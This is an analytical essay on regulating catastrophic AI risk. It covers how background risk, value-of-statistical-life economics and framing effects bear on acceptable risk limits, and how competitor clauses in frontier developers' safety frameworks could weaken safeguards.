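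### When the background risk persists

The 2% discount for a 2% background risk applies to a single year. If the background risk stays at 2% a year for 50 years, the chance of at least one catastrophe from background sources is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. This weakens the case for preventing a catastrophe now if humanity could not recover from it, since something else may well cause it later.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023) develops this point in *High Risk, Low Reward*. He challenges the view that reducing the risk of human extinction has astronomical value because so many future lives depend on it. People who hold this view often also believe that the risk is high, and Thorstad argues that the second belief undermines the first.

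In his simplest model, every century is worth the same amount, *v*, and carries the same extinction risk, *r*. Surviving the present century secures its value and the chance of later ones:

value of surviving = *v* + *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*/*r*

Cutting this century's risk by an amount *c* is therefore worth *cv*/*r*. A cut of one percentage point is worth half a century of human life if the risk is 2% a century, but only five years if it is 20%. Removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century however high *r* is, which is a lot but far from astronomical.

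The main reply is that the risk may fall in later centuries, an idea philosophers call the "time of perils" hypothesis. The *r* in the formula stands for the risk in those later centuries, and it equals today's risk only because the model holds risk constant. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, perhaps because people learn to control dangerous technologies. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth ten centuries. Thorstad responds that the fall would have to be steep and soon, and he finds the usual grounds for expecting one unconvincing. If the risk stayed at 20% for another 20 centuries before falling to 0.1%, a one-point cut today would be worth only about 16 years.

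For a regulator, then, the strength of Thorstad's argument depends on how long the background risk will last. If most of it comes from rival developers whom the government expects to regulate within five years, the risk is temporary and gives little reason to relax a target now. The argument is also about the value of the distant future. People alive today have an interest in surviving this year whatever happens in later centuries, and a background risk of 20% a century, or about 0.2% a year, reduces that interest very little.

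### What people would pay to reduce one risk among several

Economists often value safety by how much people will pay for it. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the value per statistical life. *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19* (Hammitt, 2020) gives a current figure of about $10 million for American regulation. At that price, the safeguard in the earlier example is worth about $99 billion a year when the background risk is 1% and $50 billion when it is 50%.

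A person's own risk of dying can change the price. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, argue that someone who will probably die soon gives up little by spending money on safety, because most people get less benefit from money they leave behind than from money they live to spend. They call this the "dead-anyway" effect. Hammitt expresses it in a formula, in which *s* is the chance of surviving the year:

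value per statistical life = (utility if alive − utility if dead) ÷ (*s* × benefit of an extra dollar if alive + (1 − *s*) × benefit of an extra dollar if dead)

As the chance of survival, *s*, falls, the numerator stays the same and the denominator shrinks, so the value rises. Hammitt calculates that lowering *s* from 99% to 50% raises the value from $10 million to at most $19.8 million. Lowering it from 99% to 97% raises the value by at most about 2%.

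The effect has limits even in theory. A person who pays a large sum for safety becomes poorer and values each remaining dollar more, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the "high-payment" effect. In their example, a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to remove a risk expected to cause 0.1 deaths. One person facing the entire 10% risk would be unlikely to pay that much.

Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001) reach an apparently opposite result in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*. Under reasonable assumptions about people's attitudes to money and bequests, they find that background mortality risk lowers what a person will pay to reduce a particular risk. The reduction can be substantial when the background risk is large, but is negligible when it is small. Other economists call this the "why bother" effect.

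The results differ because the economists hold different things fixed. Pratt and Zeckhauser consider a fixed cut in a person's overall chance of dying. A cut in one risk among several helps only if the other risks don't kill the person anyway.

Both effects fit into one calculation. Let *k* be the benefit of a dollar left to heirs, as a fraction of the benefit of a dollar spent while alive, and suppose the risk to be reduced is small. A background risk of *b* multiplies the benefit of reducing that risk by 1 − *b*, and the sacrifice involved in paying for it by (1 − *b*) + *bk*. The value of the reduction changes by the ratio of the two:

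(1 − *b*) ÷ ((1 − *b*) + *bk*)

If money is worthless after death, *k* is zero and the effects cancel, so the background risk makes no difference. If *k* is one half, a background risk of 50% lowers the value of the risk reduction by a third, while one of 2% lowers it by about 1%. This agrees with Eeckhoudt and Hammitt's finding that only large background risks matter much.

If a dollar is worth more to the heirs than to the person alive, *k* exceeds one and the dead-anyway effect reverses. *The Dead-Anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (Breyer and Felder, 2002) shows how this can happen. Someone with a dependent family may have most of their wealth in future earnings, which death would wipe out. Without life insurance, each remaining dollar would be worth more to the family than to the person while alive, so a higher risk of death makes that person less willing to spend money on reducing it. Breyer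 and Felder call the evidence inconclusive. They cite a questionnaire study in which people mostly offered more for a risk reduction when their initial risk was smaller, and a large panel study that found no significant effect of age or recent hospital stays.

A larger survey supports the "why bother" effect. For their mid-2000s working paper *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay*, DeShazo and Cameron asked more than 1,600 people to choose between programmes that would reduce their risk from eleven major health threats. People wanted a programme for one illness less if they thought they were at high risk from others. Having already had an illness could more than triple demand for preventing its return. These were hypothetical choices about personal health, where people could put the same money towards whichever illness worried them most. Citizens can't move an AI company's safety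 budget to natural epidemics, so a regulator can learn little from the survey about how strict to be with the company.

### Why private willingness to pay is a poor guide to regulation

Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that governments should not copy the dead-anyway effect, in which a patient who is likely to die may sensibly spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure. Public money comes from everyone, and most people will survive and could have used it for something else. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before knowing how rich or how endangered they would be. If everyone is equally wealthy, people would agree to spend so that the last dollar reduces risk by the same amount for those at high risk as for those at low risk. Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, likewise point out that spending costs the endangered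 person little but costs society the full amount.

Hammitt and Treich also show how a regulator can go wrong by adding up private valuations. Suppose two people each have $100,000 and a 90% chance of surviving the year, and care only about money they live to spend. A project would raise their risk of death by an average of 10 percentage points. By Hammitt and Treich's formula, each person needs $12,500 in compensation if both face the same increase. If they learn that one of them faces a 20-point increase and the other none, the average compensation needed rises to about $14,300. A project that pays each person $13,000 therefore passes a cost-benefit test in the first case and fails it in the second, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

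The case for ignoring the dead-anyway effect depends on most taxpayers surviving. It doesn't apply to a catastrophe that could kill everyone, because nobody would be left to use the money. With a background risk of 2%, the effect would justify paying about 2% more for each unit of total risk removed. But the background risk also means the developer's safeguard removes 2% less total risk, so the two adjustments cancel and the safeguard is worth the same as it would be with no background risk.

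### How far the limit should fall as the harm grows

The size of the catastrophe should affect the target far more than these adjustments do. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, makes this argument about a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Before it opened, people worried that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the matter around them and destroy the Earth. There were strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible, and Kent accepts that the true risk may be zero. Two groups of physicists also calculated upper bounds on the risk from astronomical evidence, such as the survival of the Moon, and said that these bounds alone were reassuring.

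One group put the probability of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. Kent multiplied this bound by a world population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. He doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. The other group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000 after revision, comes to 60,000 expected deaths.

Kent derived an acceptable level of risk from British guidance on nuclear waste. Under that guidance, operators were to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below 1 in a million a year, for accidents that might typically kill about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times larger, so Kent concluded that the risk of killing everyone should be well below 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Counting future people tightens the limit. If 10 billion people live at a time, each for 100 years, and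 humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would mean the loss of about 10¹⁷ lives. That is 10 million times the present population, which brings the limit down to 1 in 10²² a year.

In this argument the acceptable probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths. Kent regards that as the least a regulator should require, because societies are usually averse to risking very large losses. Some older rules are steeper. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites set a yearly guide value of 1 in 100,000 for accidents that kill ten or more people and 1 in 10 million for those that kill 100 or more, so a tenfold rise in deaths lowered the guide value a hundredfold. Hammitt thinks people may value avoiding catastrophic and uncertain risks more than avoiding ordinary ones, but finds only weak evidence about how much more.

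Kent's figures depend heavily on how he reads the nuclear guidance. The guidance applies to the people most exposed to a waste site, a group of a few to a few hundred. If its purpose is to protect each person in the group, the number of people doesn't matter, and a 1 in a million yearly chance of killing everyone would expose each person to exactly the permitted risk. The limit falls to 1 in 10¹⁵ only if the guidance is meant to limit total deaths.

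Kent's limits leave out the benefits of the experiment, which could include discoveries that save lives. He concedes that a full comparison of costs and benefits might justify a looser limit, but replies that developers would then have to defend the risk as worth taking and could no longer call it negligible. He answers the objection that such limits would halt all progress by arguing that further research could have greatly tightened the bounds on the collider's risk before it opened. He also accepts that people value things besides survival, though he sees less agreement about what those things are.

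The objection closest to background risk is what Kent calls the argument of dominant risk, that a new danger is acceptable if it is smaller than the dangers people already face. Some physicists and officials discussed an "asteroid test", which would allow an artificial extinction risk below about 1 in a billion a year because large asteroids already pose a risk of that size. Kent replies that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway, yet nobody would excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year because those deaths hardly showed in the statistics. He adds that people may be able to deflect asteroids, so even that risk may not be fixed. His reply seems right for a risk that someone imposes on others and could avoid, because the existing danger doesn't make the new deaths any less bad.

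A limit of 1 in 10¹⁵ would be useless for AI because nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. The principle of proportion is more practical. If a regulator accepts a yearly risk of 0.1% for a catastrophe that kills 10 million people, keeping expected deaths the same means accepting a risk of only about 1 in 800,000 for one that kills all 8 billion. Using a single limit for both would mean accepting far more expected deaths from the worse event.

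People in charge of a project may judge its risks more leniently than a regulator would. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, notes that American regulators often act against companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person. By contrast, a particle collider opened after one early model could rule out only a risk above 1 in 10,000 of destroying the Earth. The collider's advisers said this bound left "a comfortable margin of error". Johnson equates a 1-in-10,000 risk of destroying the Earth with more than 700,000 certain deaths, and argues that courts should be able to review such decisions.

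### How wording changes people's judgements

Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) found in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* that people give less weight to the same number of lives when more lives are at risk. In one experiment, participants were less willing to send clean water that would save 4,500 lives to a Rwandan refugee camp of 250,000 people than to one of 11,000. In another, participants said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. These answers imply a value of about $1,100 per life in the first case and $100 in the second.

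The arithmetic discount for background risk can't explain this, because the researchers had already fixed the number of lives saved. Some participants may have suspected that refugees saved from cholera in the larger camp would die of something else, but that would hardly explain why the value of a life differed elevenfold in the grant experiment. *Psychophysical Numbing* (Friedrich et al., 1999) reports a similar pattern. Participants who believed that braking accidents killed more people each year wanted antilock brakes to save more lives before they would support making them compulsory.

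Stating a benefit as a percentage can even make it look better than a larger one. *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings* (Slovic et al., 2004) describes an experiment in which one group rated an airport safety measure that would save 150 lives, and another rated a measure that would save 98% of 150 lives. The second measure would save three fewer people, but its average rating was higher, at 13.6 against 10.4 on a scale from 0 to 20. Slovic and colleagues suggest that 150 lives is hard to judge in isolation, while 98% is clearly close to the best possible result.

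People also care a great deal about reaching zero. Pratt and Zeckhauser consider someone who must play Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun and can pay to have one bullet removed. People feel that going from one bullet to none is worth more than going from four to three, although each removes a one-in-six chance of death. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a rational player should pay more in the four-bullet case, because with three bullets left the player has a one-half chance of dying anyway and having no use for the money. People may similarly undervalue a safeguard when the world is already very dangerous.

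Medical researchers have studied relative and absolute risk formats most closely. In *The Framing Effect of Relative and Absolute Risk*, Malenka and colleagues (1993) described two equally effective drugs to 470 patients, presenting one drug's benefit as a relative reduction in risk and the other's as an absolute reduction. About 57% of the patients chose the drug described in relative terms, and 15% chose the other. Akl and colleagues (2011) pooled similar studies in *Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions* and found that relative reductions were more persuasive than absolute ones, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but that people did not understand them any better.

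The same choice of format arises for AI. In the table below, a developer cuts its own risk from 0.5% to 0.4% a year, and the catastrophe would kill 10 million people.

| Description of the cut | Background of 2% | Background of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the developer's own risk | 20% | 20% |
| Fall in total risk, as a percentage | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Fall in total risk, in percentage points | 0.098 | 0.05 |
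| Expected deaths prevented each year | 9,800 | 5,000 |

Between the two columns, the number of deaths prevented roughly halves, but the percentage fall in total risk shrinks about fortyfold. Developers will quote the first row when they want credit for the cut and the second when they want to avoid making it. A law based on the proportional cap described earlier would have the same distortion. Limits in percentage points or expected deaths avoid this, but the regulator must still choose the number. The experiments don't help with that choice, because they show only that people's answers depend on the question.

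Public opinion on AI is hard to turn into a number for the same reason. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI development, surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2025 for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI*. It reported that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. This is strong evidence that most respondents wanted caution, but "proven safe" could mean a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 to one person and 1 in a billion to another. To get a usable figure, a regulator could ask people to choose between specific risks, describe each one both as a probability and as expected deaths, and vary the background risk between groups. If people chose higher limits when the background risk was higher, even though the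 number of added deaths was the same, their answers would reflect the framing effect as well as their tolerance for risk.

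## Deciding what changes when other developers have weaker safeguards

Suppose an AI company blocks questions about how to make dangerous pathogens, and a rival then releases an equally capable model that answers them. The first company could argue that its blocks achieve nothing, because anyone who wants the answers can get them from the rival. Some safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the developer change its safeguards in response to what other developers do.

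Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly compared a model's risk with the risk from competitors' models. They consider this unusual. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because another airline had killed more passengers. The nearest precedent they mention is biological research, where a laboratory may add little risk by working with a virus that several others already study, but those laboratories operate under strict official oversight.

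### What the clauses allow

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 the company extended this exception to cases where any rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind added a clause about other developers' safeguards in February 2025, and OpenAI added one in April.

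The table compares five developers. For Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, it uses the wording that Williams and colleagues reproduced in October 2025. (Meta, the sixth company, asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe.)

| Developer and version | Trigger | Proof required | What may change | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic judges industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a comparison with other developers' risks | A comparison with competitors, based on what Anthropic knows | Anthropic may go ahead despite the high risk | Four topics in a public report |
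| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and a finding that overall risk would not rise meaningfully | Safeguards for that capability, which must stay stronger than the rival's | A public acknowledgement, with information to support the comparison |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Its model is not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security | None specified | Recommended security levels | None specified |
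| Microsoft, February 2025 | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | An overall risk assessment | Whether the model counts as having a dangerous capability | None specified |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | None specified | Whether the model reaches a danger threshold | None specified |

OpenAI's clause requires the most proof. Microsoft's and Amazon's could have a larger effect, because they influence whether a model needs special safeguards at all. If a rival's open-weight model already gives attackers nearly as much help, a new model may add too little to reach the threshold. Its developer would then have no special safeguards to relax, so it would not have to announce a change.

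Besides its competitor clause, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains a less visible way for the company to lower its requirements. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", judged partly from public evidence about rivals' safeguards. OpenAI must meet three conditions, including a public acknowledgement, before it lowers its requirements under the competitor clause, but none of them applies to this routine judgement. A lenient reading of the baseline could therefore justify weaker safeguards without anyone invoking the clause.

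OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the "Critical" level. On 18 August 2026, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework and would "evolve" the document. Two weeks later it rated Astra as Critical, and its announcement still linked to the April 2025 version. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release, but the company does not appear to have published a replacement framework by the end of that month. The 2025 competitor clause therefore seems to remain in force.

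A separate document limits how far OpenAI can use its competitor clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the company's obligations under Californian and European law, has no such clause. If a model's residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI may not deploy it without further safeguards, whatever rivals have released. The framework compares a model's help with known biological and chemical weapons to that of tools available in 2021, so a rival's new model can't change the result. However, OpenAI still decides what level of residual risk is acceptable, and could accept more risk once rivals had made the world more dangerous.

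Williams and colleagues think the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lets developers compare their security measures with those of open models. They find it less clear whether the code allows the same comparison for safety measures, such as blocking dangerous requests.

### Anthropic's change of policy in 2026

In the May 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026, it replaced this promise with a list of measures it would take as a company and a list of measures it recommended for the whole industry. It no longer promises to follow the second list on its own.

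Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each company's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. The developer that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

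It also says that the old policy required acceptable risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That overlooks the competitor clause in the May 2025 version, which allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to reduce it. The old promise was therefore already conditional, and the new policy made the condition much more prominent.

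In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three practical reasons for the change:

- Tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.
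- Governments had acted slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. The research organisation RAND had described its top level of security for model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. It argues that openly changing the policy was better, and an honest statement of what a company will do does seem more useful than a strict-sounding promise that requires little. But the three reasons support different changes. A company can't promise a safeguard that it can't put in place alone, but it could still promise not to build the model that needs it. Anthropic doesn't make that promise, on the grounds that rivals would build such models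 anyway.

The gap between Anthropic's own plans and its industry-wide recommendations grows as models become more dangerous. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own industry-wide recommendation. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans a set of activities instead, such as security research, detailed logs of AI development and better tests of its safeguards. It says it cannot guarantee on its own how safe such advanced AI will be.

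Anthropic intends two kinds of document to keep pressure on it. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that the company will grade itself against but does not treat as hard commitments. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, describe the risks from its models and explain whether the benefits justify them.

### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

The Risk Reports are where Anthropic has to explain any use of competitors' behaviour. It defines "marginal risk analysis" as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower once one considers the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and relies partly on this argument to go ahead, it must also discuss:

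- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment of risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its existing models or building more advanced ones;
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors, must also approve it. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

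These rules should let readers see both figures, which a claim of low marginal risk alone would not. But Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high, whether it relied on the comparison, and whether the comparison played a major role. Relying on marginal risk does not in itself require an outside review, although the Trust can ask for one. The policy also sets no numerical limit on either kind of risk, so it works more as a duty to explain than as a safety target.

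### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out what the company will do in three situations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

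| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
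| Strong evidence shows that one competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the case that prompted the policy change, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic does not commit to delaying in that case, but it clarified in April 2026 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

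The commitment to match careful competitors can also fail to get started. Suppose two developers with weak safeguards both adopt it. Each promises to strengthen its safeguards once it has strong evidence that the other can contain the risk. Neither can yet produce such evidence, so both can keep their promises without changing anything. One of them has to strengthen its safeguards first, or both have to agree to do so on the same date.

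The promise to copy a better safeguard is easier to trigger, because it takes only one competitor to set a higher standard. Suppose a rival finds a filter that halves the risk of misuse and costs $5 million to run. If Anthropic could install an equivalent for the same price, it would have to make a significant effort to do so, even if no other developer adopted the filter. However, a safeguard that is cheap with a rival's design may be expensive with Anthropic's, in which case Anthropic would not have to copy it.

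### Three checks on a rival's model

A developer that wants to lower its safeguards has to know a lot about a rival's model. Williams and colleagues say the developer should check three things: whether the rival's model has passed the capability threshold, whether it lacks equivalent safeguards, and whether lowering the developer's own safeguards would leave total risk roughly unchanged.

Developers struggle with the first check even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections without establishing that the model needed them. A developer knows less about a rival's model and may have to rely on published test scores, which might exaggerate the model's abilities or come from a different kind of test.

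Safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. A company may keep some of them secret so that attackers can't study them, and a safeguard applied during training may leave no obvious trace in the model's answers. Two developers can also get the same protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', especially under commercial pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, which could provide better evidence. But Williams and colleagues found nothing in the frameworks about how companies would carry out any of the three checks.

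Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, reporting on an essay that OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, says the company often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. If so, OpenAI could rarely "rigorously confirm" that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, as its own clause requires.

The answer to the third check depends on the type of risk. For deliberate misuse, total risk stays the same only under the three conditions given earlier, about what attackers know, how easily they can switch and whether they gain from combining models. Accidents and loss of control usually become more likely with each poorly safeguarded system, as in the earlier examples of medical advice and escaped models. Williams and colleagues add that structural risks, which come from how AI changes institutions and incentives, may also grow as more companies deploy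 risky systems.

A competitor clause is therefore plausibly justified for some kinds of misuse, but there is very little justification for applying it to the other risks. OpenAI applies its clause to each capability area separately, so it can treat these risks differently. However, the areas it tracks include AI self-improvement, where a rival's weaker safeguards would do little to reduce the danger from OpenAI's own model.

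### Two developers and two kinds of risk

Suppose two developers run equally capable models. A model poses a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe if its safeguards are weak and a 0.1% risk if they are strong. In one case the catastrophe is an accident, and the two models' risks are independent. In the other, a single group of attackers always picks the model with the weaker safeguards.

| Safeguards | Total risk, independent accidents | Total risk, attackers pick the weakest |
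|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| One weak, one strong | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Both strong | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The accident figures come from the formula for independent risks. For example, if one developer has weak safeguards (a 1% risk) and the other has strong ones (a 0.1% risk), the total risk is 1 − 0.99 × 0.999, or about 1.1%. Strengthening one developer's safeguards lowers the total by about 0.9 percentage points whether the other's are weak or strong, so a company has no reason to relax its own safeguards because a rival's are weak.

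When attackers pick the weakest model, one developer can't make the public safer by strengthening its safeguards while the other's stay weak. A company in this position can correctly say so, but if both developers strengthen their safeguards, total risk falls from 1% to 0.1%.

The cost of strong safeguards may keep companies from adopting them voluntarily. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage and strong safeguards would cost each of two companies $100 million a year. If both companies adopt them, they spend $200 million and prevent $900 million of expected damage. If only one does, it spends $100 million and prevents no damage.

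Whether a company strengthens its safeguards after its rival has done so depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for. If it expects to bear 20% of any such loss, matching the rival saves it $180 million, more than the $100 million the safeguards cost. It will act if it is sure the rival will, so a credible mutual promise could be enough. If it expects to bear only 5%, matching saves it just $45 million. It would then keep its weaker safeguards even after the rival had strengthened its own, and only a binding rule or greater liability would change its decision.

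The common rule has to cover nearly everyone to stop attackers who can switch freely. Suppose there are ten developers instead of two, and nine have strong safeguards. The attackers use the tenth, so total risk is still 1%. For independent accidents, the same partial coverage lowers total risk from about 9.6% to 1.9%, which is most of the possible improvement. A national regulator that can't reach foreign developers can therefore reduce accident risk a lot, but may do little about attackers who can easily use a foreign model.

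### How sure the developer has to be

Real attackers don't always find or use the model with the weakest safeguards. Suppose the first of the two developers has strong safeguards and believes its rival's are weak. Let *p* be the probability that this belief is correct. Let *q* be the probability that attackers would use the first developer's model even if the rival's safeguards were weaker, perhaps because the first developer's model is better known.

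If the rival really is weak, lowering the first developer's safeguards raises total risk only when the attackers would have used its model anyway. The increase is then 0.9*q* percentage points. If the rival is actually strong, the first developer becomes the new weakest model, and total risk rises by the full 0.9 points. The expected increase is:

0.9 × [(1 − *p*) + *pq*] percentage points

Suppose the developer is 95% sure that its rival's safeguards are weak, and there is a 10% chance that the attackers would stay with the developer's model anyway. The expected increase in risk is about 0.13 points, which exceeds an added-risk cap of 0.1. If the attackers were certain to switch, the developer would need to be about 89% sure that its rival's safeguards are weak to stay within the cap.

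If a developer wrongly thinks its rival's safeguards are weak and lowers its own, it makes the catastrophe up to ten times as likely. The opposite mistake wastes some money on safeguards that do less good than the developer believes. This difference justifies OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation, and it means the lack of a stated standard of proof in some of the other clauses is a serious gap.

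Attackers may also combine models. If their chance of success were 1% with one weakly safeguarded model and 1.5% with two, lowering the second company's safeguards would add half a percentage point of risk, even though attackers could already use the first company's model. The formula leaves this out, so it gives only a minimum for the added risk when combining models helps attackers.

### The race to the bottom

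Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. Williams and colleagues describe two ways such clauses could weaken safety across the industry. One careless company could trigger a sudden race to the bottom, as others cut their safeguards to avoid a competitive disadvantage. Standards could also slip gradually through many small cuts that each look harmless, much like the risk creep that a moving baseline allows.

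OpenAI's clause requires its safeguards to stay more protective than the rival's, which is meant to prevent the race. Suppose three developers all have strong safeguards, and then the third drops to weak ones, with a risk of 1%. Under OpenAI's condition, the other two could each let their own risk rise to 0.9%, but they would have to stay below 1%. Their safeguards would then be only slightly better than the third developer's and far weaker than when they began. If accidents are independent, total risk would rise from 1.2% to about 2.8%, so preventing that increase would depend mostly on OpenAI's other condition, that overall risk must not rise meaningfully.

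The condition is also useful because it stops two developers from each using the other to justify weaker safeguards. Suppose the third developer, which started the decline, later returns to strong safeguards. The other two might each cite the other's 0.9% risk as a reason to stay where they are. If both had to follow OpenAI's wording, they couldn't do so, because each would have to be safer than the other. Under a clause without this condition, such as the one Anthropic had in 2025, each could keep citing the other indefinitely, and the weakest model available to attackers would still have a 0.9% risk.

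Biased estimates could still cause a slow decline in safety. Suppose each company aims for 5% less risk than its rival but underestimates its own risk by 10%. It would end up about 6% riskier than the rival while believing it was safer. If ten companies did this, each responding to the one before, a risk of 1% would grow to about 1.7%.

The developers' best reply is that refusing to respond to competitors can also make the world more dangerous. Suppose accident risk depends on how many people use a system, and the two developers in the example have equal numbers of users. The careful one has a risk of 0.1% and the careless one 1%, for a total of 1.1%. If the careful developer shuts down and all its users move to the careless one, the careless system's risk roughly doubles, to 2.0%. Anthropic's warning about pausing alone could be right in such a case.

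That is an argument for staying in business with strong safeguards. If the careful developer stayed but adopted weak safeguards, total risk would be about 2.0%, the same as if it shut down. Weaker safeguards would help only if strong ones drove away so many customers that the developer had in effect left the market. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can also attract customers and staff, and prepare a company for stricter laws.

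Anthropic also claims that a careful company does more good at the frontier. For its presence there to make the world safer, a developer whose system adds 0.1 percentage points of risk has to lower its rivals' risk by more than 0.1 points, through research, example or lobbying. If its system adds 1 point, the reduction has to be more than 1 point. Weaker safeguards therefore make it harder for a developer to justify its own risk by its good influence on others.

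### Background risk that the developer helps create

A developer is sometimes partly responsible for a rival's behaviour, which competitor clauses treat as given. Suppose a company's release leads a careless rival to release its own model six months early, and that model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe a year. The extra six months add about 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. A comparison that takes the rival's model as given would count all of this risk as background and might show that the first company added none.

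A proper estimate of added risk would also account for what rivals would do if the company held its model back, but a company will find it easy to believe that they would do the same anyway. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis depends on this counterfactual because it covers only risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose. The required comparison of capabilities and safeguards shows what rivals are doing, but not whether they would have done it if the company had held back.

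There is some evidence that developers respond to one another. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy in 2023, and says that policy encouraged them. Competitor clauses spread between developers similarly in 2024 and 2025. This timing doesn't prove that one company caused another's decision, since all of them faced the same public and political pressure. But it is hard to explain if each company's safety policy is fixed whatever the others do.

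### Whether rivals would accept a common rule

In a November 2026 essay, OpenAI calls for shared standards that would require developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI argues that such standards would keep more cautious laboratories from being at a competitive disadvantage. It also says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. Amodei has proposed legislation that would bind both Anthropic and its competitors.

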